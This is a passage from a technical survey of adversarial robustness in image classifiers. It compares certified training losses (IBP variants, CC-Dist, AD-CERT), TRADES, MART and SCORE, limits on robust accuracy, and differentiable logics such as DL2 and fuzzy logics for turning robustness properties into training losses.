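| l∞ radius | Objective | α | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Plain IBP | 1 | 68.06% | 56.18% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.09% | **63.78%** |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 80.11% | 63.24% |
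| 2/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.095 | **80.61%** | 61.65% |
| 8/255 | Plain IBP | 1 | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35% | **35.44%** |
| 8/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.5 | **53.97%** | 35.04% |

At the smaller radius, CC-IBP gains 12 points of standard accuracy and almost 8 points of certified accuracy over plain IBP, even though the plain IBP network was twice as wide. At the larger radius, the mixed losses still improve standard accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but they improve certified accuracy by less than half a point.

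As α rises, standard accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy often rises at first and then falls. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the same pattern in reverse on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α was lowered from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose and then collapsed. Certified accuracy is low when α is too high because the network, though easy to verify, is wrong too often, and it is low when α is too small because the verifier can no longer prove that the network's predictions are robust, even though more of them are correct.

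The best α therefore depends on the verifier that will check the finished network. It is larger when the verifier is weaker, and also when the radius is larger, because branch and bound is less effective there. This makes α harder to set than ε, because the expected input changes alone don't determine it.

### The closest approximation did not give the best model

Earlier work assumed that a training loss closer to the true worst-case loss would give better networks, which suggests choosing the α that brings the two closest. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks at five values of α for each radius. They then estimated each network's worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin on 100 held-out images. The best network was the one with the lowest sum of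 standard loss and estimated worst-case loss.

The α with the smallest approximation error did not necessarily produce the best networks. On average, the best networks' training losses were above the branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is more certain because branch and bound gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss when stopped early. A training loss above that bound must also be above the true worst case, but a training loss below it could still be above the true value.

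The two-neuron example suggests that training on an exaggerated loss can help if the loss penalises networks that are hard to verify. Surprisingly, training with verifiers whose bounds are tighter than IBP's has also usually produced worse networks, which researchers attribute to losses that are less smooth and harder to minimise.

### Tuning on the test images, and the results as of 2026

De Palma and colleagues tuned their main results on the same images they used to report accuracy, as was standard in the field. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) measured the effect of this practice in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method, they searched for the *Pareto front*, the settings at which neither standard nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. When they tuned on held-out training images instead of test images, the fronts were worse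 throughout at 2/255 and almost throughout at 8/255. Having fewer training images may explain some of the difference, but published accuracies are probably too high.

Their search also showed that researchers had tuned the older methods poorly. The table lists three of these methods first, each at the retuned setting with the highest certified accuracy, and then newer or different approaches. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

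| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR, retuned by the same | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by the same | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / **30.67** |
| CC-Dist, from De Palma | **81.55** / 64.60 | **55.13** / 35.52 | **43.78** / 27.88 |
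| AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / **65.08** | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet, a special architecture | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / **40.39** | 25.69 / 18.18 |

CC-Dist and AD-CERT both use a *teacher*, an adversarially trained network of the same design. CC-Dist adds a term to CC-IBP that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. AD-CERT replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a term that trains the network to reproduce, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered ones. AD-CERT no longer equals the attack loss at α = 0, so it is not expressive in the formal sense. It still has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 2/255, so meeting the exact definition does not seem necessary for good results.

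Melis and colleagues also trained both methods with the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%, although CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43% over six runs with a different teacher, so much of that gap may come from the choice of teacher and tuning. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP had higher certified accuracy than either newer objective.

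At 8/255, the choice among these objectives barely affects certified accuracy. All five ReLU methods, including plain IBP, certify between 34.9% and 35.9% of images. *CTBENCH* (2024), a shared library and benchmark for certified training, found that networks trained by different methods make many of the same mistakes. SortNet certifies about 4.5 points more by using an architecture whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, but it falls far behind at the smaller radii.

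### Tuning the same losses for accuracy under attack

A designer who does not need proofs can instead tune α for accuracy under attack. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tried this against *catastrophic overfitting* in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this happened about halfway through training. Adding the IBP loss, through either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP, prevented it, even at 24/255.

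At a perturbation radius of 24/255, certified training with a one-step attack also gave better robustness than five-step PGD training, with less computation. This advantage appeared in only some of the settings tested. With shallower networks and longer training, plain IBP outperformed ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10.

MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP also differ on deep networks in a way that isn't apparent on the usual seven-layer network. IBP intervals can widen at every layer until the verified loss is very large. If the attack loss is 1 and the verified loss is 1,000,000, then at α = 0.1 the MTL-IBP loss is about 100,000 and the Exp-IBP loss is about 4. When the researchers tuned both losses for verifiability on an 18-layer network at a perturbation radius of 8/255, IBP could certify almost 20% of images for the network trained with Exp-IBP but practically none for the one trained with MTL-IBP.

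They also proposed *ForwAbs*, a penalty that needs one extra network evaluation instead of two. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, leaves out the ReLUs and computes how wide the output interval could become. For the two-neuron network this gives 8, while the IBP interval, from −1 to 6, has a width of 7. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting.

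## Separating accuracy from stability in the loss

A worst-case loss gives each example a single number, which is high whether the model is wrong about the original input or right about it but wrong about a nearby one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) separated these two failures in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and gave the second its own adjustable weight. Their loss, TRADES, became a standard baseline, but researchers still dispute the trade-off in the paper's title.

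### Standard error and boundary error

If an example counts towards the worst-case error, either the classifier is already wrong at the original input x, or it is right at x and wrong at some other point of the ball. These cases cannot overlap, so

worst-case error = standard error + boundary error

where the *boundary error* is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack, the boundary error is at least 41.5%, so most of its failures under attack are images it would otherwise classify correctly.

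A designer can minimise the standard error plus β times the boundary error. For β between 0 and 1, this equals (1 − β) times the standard error plus β times the worst-case error. *Generalist++* (2025) describes the corresponding family of losses, in which β = 0 gives ordinary training, β = 1 gives adversarial training, and β = 1/2 gives an equal mix of the two.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the choice of β matters a lot. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, and an attacker can move any input into a stripe with the opposite label.

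| Classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true labels | **0%** | 100% | 100% |
| Always positive | 50% | **0%** | **50%** |

The weighted sum is β for the true classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so minimizing it favors the true classifier only when β < 0.5. The conflict comes from requiring every point in the ball to have the original input's label. Under the error-region definition, the true classifier would have no error.

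### The TRADES loss

Gradient descent can minimise neither of the two error counts, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both with a surrogate φ. With labels −1 and +1 and a score f(x), the loss is

φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ in the ball of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ)

When the model gives different answers at x and x′, the product f(x) · f(x′) is negative, which makes the second term large. This term doesn't contain the label y, so it measures only stability, and training can also apply it to unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues prove that a transformed version of the first term, added to the second, bounds how far the worst-case error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. They also show that the bound is almost exact for some distributions and models.

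The version in common use, which *SORA* (2026) writes out, handles any number of classes:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f returns class probabilities, and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over classes of p · ln(p/q), which is zero only when p and q are equal. The weight β corresponds to 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues call the extension to many classes a heuristic, and this extension moves λ from inside the surrogate to outside it, so their theorem does not directly cover this loss.

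The PGD attack now looks for the input whose prediction differs most from the prediction at x, regardless of the label. It has to start from a slightly shifted copy of x because the divergence is at its minimum at x itself, where both its value and its gradient are zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031:

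| β | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, standard accuracy falls by only 0.25 points across the whole range of β.

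The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is β = 6, which *SORA* still used in 2026. This weight would be unreasonable if the loss counted errors, because a correct but unstable answer would be penalized six times as much as a wrong one. It works here because the divergence is often much smaller than the cross-entropy. With two classes, if the correct class has probability 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x′, the divergence is 0.226 and the cross-entropy at x′ is 0.511.

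With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 84.9% standard accuracy and 56.6% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Much of the gain in robustness seems to come from other training choices. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on 18-layer networks under matched settings. Adversarial training reached 82.5% standard accuracy and 48.4% under AutoAttack, and TRADES reached 81.5% and 49.1%. The trade can also reverse. In *FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, switching from adversarial training to TRADES slightly raised standard accuracy and noticeably lowered robustness.

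### More weight on misclassified examples

The boundary error counts only examples that the classifier gets right. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) studied the ones it gets wrong. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the network with one of the two sets left unperturbed. Robustness on test images fell sharply when this was the misclassified set, but only slightly when it was the correctly classified set. Adding a KL stability term also helped more on the misclassified set.

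Their loss, MART, puts these findings into one formula:

BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) · (1 − f_y(x))

The last factor is one minus the probability that the model gives the correct class at x, so the stability term has the most weight where the model is wrong. Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a second term, −ln(1 − the largest probability of any wrong class), to the usual −ln f_y(x′). Here λ is a plain weight, like β in TRADES.

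The table compares the losses on two examples with two classes, using the same altered input for all three and a weight of 6:

| Probability of the correct class at x, then x′ | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART | Stability term in TRADES | Stability term in MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 (right) | 0.511 | 1.463 | 1.157 | 1.358 | 0.136 |
| 0.2, 0.1 (wrong) | 2.303 | 1.876 | 4.818 | 0.266 | 0.213 |

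Most of the stability penalty in TRADES comes from the example that the model gets right, and MART cuts the penalty on that example by 90%. MART's loss also rewards the correct label at the altered input, while TRADES rewards it only at the original.

The derivation of MART is weaker than the experiment behind it. Wang and colleagues start from error counts and add a penalty when a misclassified example receives a different answer after the attack. With two classes this never happens, because the answers before and after the attack are both wrong and there is only one wrong class. The penalty affects two-class problems only when KL divergence replaces the count.

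On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with MART had 83.1% standard accuracy and 55.6% under 20-step PGD, against 82.9% and 50.3% for TRADES. On a larger network, the lead under PGD shrank to about two points. None of these tests used AutoAttack, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced MART's factor with one based on distance from the decision boundary and found little effect, which suggests that the exact weighting matters little. *A3T* (2022) disagrees with MART's strategy. It argues that a model misclassifies an example because examples of another class lie close by, and that MART adds more conflicting examples to that space. *A3T* instead creates altered copies with a lower loss, so that misclassified examples affect the boundary less.

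### Matching the labels at the altered input

TRADES and MART both accept the trade-off and try to manage it. Pang and colleagues argue that it may come from a mistake in the definition of robust error. Write p(x) for the true probabilities of the labels at x and q(x) for the model's. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary cross-entropy training has the truth, q = p, as its population minimiser.
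2. The usual robust error is the average over x of the largest KL(p(x) ‖ q(x′)) in the ball, so it asks the prediction at x′ to match the label probabilities at x.
3. If those probabilities vary inside the ball, the truth has a positive robust error, and a flatter model can have a lower one.
4. A definition of robustness should not rank the truth below another model.
5. The prediction at x′ should therefore match the label probabilities at x′.

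Suppose inputs A and B are equally common and an attacker can turn either into the other. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B.

| Model's probabilities at A and B | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the truth) | 0.269 | **0** |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | **0.063** | 0.072 |

The flat model has the lowest possible usual error. The last column shows Pang and colleagues' replacement, the *self-consistent robust error* (SCORE), which is the average over x of the largest KL(p(x′) ‖ q(x′)) in the ball. The truth always has a SCORE of zero. SCORE is in effect a smooth version of the error-region risk and has the same practical drawback, which is that the training data don't contain the label probabilities at altered inputs. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how these probabilities change around each image, but the estimates were too noisy to train on.

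### Bounds between the two errors

They therefore looked for a way to reduce SCORE indirectly. The step requires a true distance D in place of KL, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The prediction at x′ can be no farther from p(x′) than the distance from p(x′) to p(x) plus the distance from p(x) to the prediction. Taking the largest value in each ball and averaging gives the upper bound below, and similar steps give the lower one:

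|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

The constant C is the average over x of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) for x′ in the ball around x. It measures how fast the true label probabilities change, and it doesn't depend on the model.

For inputs A and B, if distance is the difference in the probability of label 1, then C = 0.3. The true probabilities have a usual error of 0.3 and a SCORE of 0, and the flat model has 0.15 for both. Pushing the usual error below C therefore forces SCORE up. In a one-dimensional experiment where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell during training until the usual error reached roughly that value, then rose. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adversarially trained networks often get worse if training continues too long. On real images C is unknown, so practitioners can't use it to decide when to stop training.

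The same inequality links adversarial training to TRADES. If D replaces KL and cross-entropy in both objectives, then for any model and any β ≥ 1

usual error ≤ TRADES error ≤ (1 + 2β) · usual error

By the triangle inequality, the distance from p(x) to q(x′) is at most the distance from p(x) to q(x) plus the distance from q(x) to q(x′), which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the distance from q(x) to q(x′) is at most the distance from q(x) to p(x) plus the distance from p(x) to q(x′), and each of these is at most the largest distance in the usual error. So when one objective is small, the other is too, but they may select different models. At β = 6 the upper limit is 13 times the lower one. The lower bound can fail without the condition β ≥ 1. At β = 0, for example, the truth has a TRADES error of zero for A and B, but its usual error is still 0.3. The result as stated doesn't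 cover KL or squared error, because neither satisfies the triangle inequality.

True distances turned out to train poorly. With the sum of absolute differences, an 18-layer network reached at best 70.0% standard accuracy and 47.8% under PGD, compared with 82.7% and 53.0% for KL. A further theorem extends a weaker form of the bounds to increasing convex functions of a distance, such as squared error, and this is what Pang and colleagues used:

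| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, TRADES with KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| 18 layers, TRADES with clipped squared error | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| 28 layers, earlier best method, a million generated images | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| 28 layers, TRADES with squared error, same images | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The gains show that squared error is a good loss for adversarial training, but they do not directly test the new definition, because training still compared predictions at x′ with labels or predictions at x. Some of the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy remained. On the 28-layer network, lowering β from 6 to 4 improved both, but lowering it further to 2 raised standard accuracy by 1.4 points and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0.

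### How much the definition explains

In the example with inputs A and B, the true probabilities and the flat model both make label 1 the most likely everywhere, so they are equally accurate. Pang and colleagues assume, when they measure accuracy, that the most likely label never changes inside a ball. Under this assumption, with two classes, the usual error compares each prediction only with label probabilities that favour the same class, so moving a prediction from the wrong side of one half to the right side cannot increase the error. Given unlimited data and a free choice of function, minimising the usual error therefore need not reduce accuracy. The definition can account for probabilities that are too flat, but a loss of accuracy requires something more, such as labels that change inside the ball, too little data or a network that is too limited.

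Proofs that the trade-off is unavoidable often rely on changing labels, as the striped example does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises a better-known example, in which many features are each weakly linked to the label. Suppose one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 others has an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, with a variance of 1. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy as long as the attacker cannot change that feature's sign. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a related explanation for real images, that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but can be erased by small perturbations.

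Whether SCORE removes this conflict depends on how the "true label" of an altered input is defined. Under the distribution in the example, an input with reversed weak features almost certainly belongs to the other class, so the accurate classifier should change its prediction. But if the weak features are faint textures in a photograph of a cat, people will still see a cat. SCORE takes its labels from the data distribution, which may provide little information about images that only an attacker would produce.

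The classes also overlap in the earlier threshold example with unequal classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes overlap in real image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the l∞ norm, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. After they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the gap was at least three times the radius in all four collections they measured. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy at radius r, because a shift smaller than r cannot bring an input closer to another class than to its own.

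Such a classifier exists for the images measured, but finding one that works on new images is harder, as Prach and Lampert's constructions showed. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Training with TRADES at β = 6 and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and standard accuracy by 0.2 points compared with TRADES alone. Extra data can produce much larger gains in both accuracies. Wang, Zou and colleagues report that one large network trained with TRADES reached 84.2% standard accuracy and 56.4% under PGD, while a similar network trained on the same loss with 500,000 extra unlabelled images reached 89.7% and 63.1%. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* cites a theoretical result in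 which infinite data remove the trade-off. Pang and colleagues accept that limited data can cause a trade-off even under SCORE.

### Limits from uncertain labels

Some images have no certain label, and more data cannot change that. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a distribution. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that robustness raises this limit, because each input's label must also hold throughout the ball around it, which conflicts with neighbours that have different labels. Smoothing the classes over a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 5.4% to 9.7% on one artificial data set, while on another it rose only from 8.5% to 9.2%.

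Under the strictest definition, a classifier cannot be robust at x if any label other than its prediction is possible there, so an image that is a cat nine times out of ten counts as a complete failure. With K classes, the lowest possible robust error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, or 5.6% for ten classes and a Bayes error of 5%. This bound has little bearing on ordinary benchmarks, which score each image against one recorded label.

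For the usual definition, Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The highest certified accuracy reported so far, about 65%, is consistent with this limit, but the adversarially trained network in De Palma's study reached 73.3% under AutoAttack at the same radius. Both figures could be correct only if AutoAttack missed a great many failures. The estimated limit is probably too low, because the estimation method spreads probability around each training image in a space of 3,072 dimensions and can create overlaps that the images themselves do not show. Zhang and Sun respond to the evidence of separation by noting that people disagree about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement shows that the labels are uncertain, but it does not establish a limit on accuracy near 67%.

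Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a different method and estimate a higher limit. They measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, data and the quality of generated images, and their fitted curves level off near 90%. In a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. The best networks at the time had close to 100% standard accuracy and just over 70% accuracy under l∞ attacks. On these estimates, mismatched labels account for about 10 points of that gap, and better training, more data and larger networks could close the remaining almost 20 points. Bartoldson and colleagues expect this to be slow, and consider large gains from scale alone impractical.

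### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still find the trade-off in practice but disagree about its cause. *FrameShield* calls it intrinsic to robust optimisation. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that some of the accuracy is lost for almost no gain in robustness. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could make it misclassify. Using smaller perturbations on these images during training improved standard accuracy and left robustness nearly unchanged, while doing so on the remaining images badly reduced robustness. MART emphasises misclassified images, which are a different group, so the two findings are compatible.

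Their method uses weaker attacks on the fragile images and lets the network's internal representation change with the input as long as the predicted label stays the same. This resembles SCORE, which also lets the model's probabilities vary inside the ball. They report that their method balances accuracy and robustness better than 14 related methods on three image datasets.

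## Robustness written as a logical property and translated into a loss

Adversarial training requires the right label at every point of the ball, while TRADES requires outputs that stay close to the output for the original input. A designer can write each requirement as a logical formula, prove which formula is stronger, give each one to a verifier and translate it into a training loss by fixed rules. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared four such formulas.

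### Four properties and which imply which

Let x be an input with label y, and let x′ be any input within ε of it. The network returns a vector f with one output per class, and f_y is the output for the correct class.

| Property | What must hold at every x′ in the ball | Extra parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | f_y(x′) is the largest output | none |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x′) > η | η, a probability |
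| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ, the largest allowed output change |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | L, the largest allowed ratio of output change to input change |

The two classification properties depend on the label. Standard and Lipschitz robustness do not, so a network with constant output satisfies both perfectly.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because the input moves by at most ε inside the ball. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the output can change by at most 1. The converse fails because standard robustness does not depend on how far the input moved within the ball. A model whose output rises by 0.05 when the input moves by 0.001 can satisfy standard robustness with δ = 0.05, but Lipschitz robustness would require an L of at least 50. Casadio and colleagues add that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz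 robust for any L. This is true of functions that jump, but a ReLU network always has some finite L, even if it is too large to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then match the correct one. This can fail with a lower η. With η = 0.4, a network could give the correct class 0.42 and a wrong class 0.55. Classification robustness does not imply the strong property when η is at least 0.5, because probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can give the right answer while the correct class stays below one half. The strong property also limits the worst-case loss, since f_y stays above η exactly when the largest cross-entropy in the ball is below −ln η. That limit is ln 2 for η = 0.5, and 0.654 for the value of 0.52 that Casadio and colleagues used.

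Neither standard nor Lipschitz robustness implies a classification property or is implied by one. They are connected only when the network already favours the correct class by a clear margin. If the correct class's output at x exceeds every other output by more than 2δ, and no output changes by more than δ when x is perturbed, the predicted class cannot change.

### Uncertain images

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two handwritten sevens, one clear and one that looks almost as much like a 9 as a 7. The table uses their example with δ = 0.1, assuming that nearly all the remaining probability goes to 9.

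| Probability of "7" at x, then x′ | Standard robustness | Classification robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, then 83% | holds | holds |
| 85%, then 45% | fails | fails |
| 51%, then 91% | fails | holds |
| 51%, then 49% | holds | fails |

Casadio and colleagues favor standard robustness on the ambiguous image. They argue that a little noise should not make a network nearly certain, and that a drop from 51% to 49% is harmless. This makes sense for users who read the probabilities, but a user who sees only the final label would notice the drop and miss the jump to 91%. Strong classification robustness with η = 0.52 fails on this image regardless of the noise, because the ball includes the original image, where the probability is only 51%.

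The classification properties conflict with the labels when the true label changes inside the ball. Lipschitz robustness conflicts with the labels when the network has to give confident outputs. If a network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, its slope between two images of different classes must be at least one divided by the distance between them. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, found that limiting the slope everywhere to less than about 4 would keep the training error from reaching zero on common image collections. The closest CIFAR-10 pair that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.212 apart, would need a slope of 4.7. A network that only has to choose the right class can do so with a much smaller slope, because its outputs need only pass from just above one half to just below it.

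Lassance and colleagues therefore apply the limit only within a radius r of each training input. If r is less than half the distance between the closest training inputs of different classes, a model can have a slope of zero within these regions and still classify every training input correctly.

### From a formula to a penalty

A *differentiable logic* is a set of rules that turn a formula into a number gradient descent can work on. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one in which zero means "satisfied" and larger numbers mean worse violations:

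- "t is at most t′" becomes max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which t exceeds its bound.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either is zero.

A table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) appears to swap the last two rules. If "and" were translated as a product, the loss would treat "A and B" as satisfied even if only one of them held.

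Standard robustness becomes a loss in three steps:

1. The requirement ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ has the form "t is at most t′", so its penalty is max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ).
2. "For every x′ in the ball" becomes the largest penalty over the ball, which PGD approximates from below.
3. A weight λ between 0 and 1 balances this penalty against the ordinary loss.

The full objective is

λ · ℓ(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) · max over x′ in the ball of max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ)

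Like TRADES, this loss has one term for accuracy and one for stability, but it penalises only output changes larger than δ. At δ = 0 it penalises every change. If δ is larger than any change in the network's output, the penalty is zero and the network trains on the accuracy term alone.

Fischer and colleagues use projection to keep the search for a violation inside the ball. The condition that x′ lies in the ball could also become a penalty, but they advise against this because the two penalties can differ greatly in size, and the search then tends to reduce only one of them.

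For Lipschitz robustness, L‖x′ − x‖ replaces δ. For strong classification robustness, the penalty is max(0, η − f_y(x′)). Plain classification robustness can also be given a DL2 loss, though Casadio and colleagues write that it has none because choosing the largest output is not differentiable. Fischer and colleagues express "the predicted class is y" as a series of comparisons, each requiring another class to have a lower output than y. Apart from a term for exact ties, the penalty is the sum of max(0, f_i − f_y) over the other classes. If the correct class has probability 0.30 and the others 0.45 and 0.25, the penalty is 0.15.

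*Fuzzy logics* use truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, give a comparison rule that all the fuzzy logics they study can share. For positive quantities, "t is at most t′" has truth value 1 if it holds, and otherwise 1 − (t − t′)/(t + t′). For two statements with truth values a and b, *product logic* defines "and" as ab and "or" as a + b − ab. *Gödel logic* defines "and" as the smaller of the two values and "or" as the larger. Subtracting the truth value from 1 gives a penalty.

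Suppose two output changes should both be at most 0.1 but are 0.3 (A) and 0.15 (B):

| Formula | DL2 penalty | Product truth value | Product penalty | Gödel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The DL2 penalty for a comparison depends on the units. Multiplying the outputs and bounds by ten multiplies the DL2 penalty by ten but leaves the fuzzy penalty unchanged. The fuzzy penalty also increases more slowly as violations grow. With a bound of 0.05, its slope is 10 just above the bound and only 0.33 at a change of 0.5, while the DL2 slope is 1 at both points. Fuzzy training therefore corrects small violations most strongly and the largest ones relatively weakly.

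### Why no logic has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied such rules as rewards for learning robot controllers. Three properties of "and" are useful but incompatible:

- *Idempotence*: "A and A" has the same value as A.
- *Associativity*: the grouping of the parts does not matter.
- *Shadow-lifting*: when all parts have the same value, improving any one of them improves the whole.

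Idempotence and associativity conflict with shadow-lifting. Suppose the three parts of one task score 1, 1 and 1.01, and those of another score 1, 1.01 and 1.01, where higher is better. Idempotence and associativity allow equal scores to merge, so both tasks get the same value as "1 and 1.01". Shadow-lifting requires the second task to score higher, because its second part scores higher and its other parts score the same.

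| Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (sum of penalties) | no | yes | yes |
| Product logic | no | yes | yes |
| Gödel logic (minimum) | yes | yes | no |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule | yes | no | yes |

Affeldt and colleagues checked seven logics in Rocq, a program that verifies proofs, and found that none had every desirable property. They also found errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs.

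These gaps affect training. In DL2, writing a requirement twice doubles its weight. In Gödel logic, only the worst-satisfied part receives a gradient. Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, can stop training altogether because it computes "and" as max(a + b − 1, 0). If both truth values are 0.2, the result is 0 and stays at 0 after a small change to either value, so the gradient is zero. Fischer and colleagues use this case to argue for DL2, whose penalties still have a nonzero gradient there.

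Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no rule for "and" can be smooth everywhere, idempotent (combining a score with itself returns that score) and correct in sign (negative exactly when some part fails). If one part scores exactly zero, the whole must score zero however high the other part is, so raising one part alone from (0, 0) has no effect. A smooth function that is flat in each part separately at (0, 0) is also flat when both parts rise together, but idempotence requires a slope of one.

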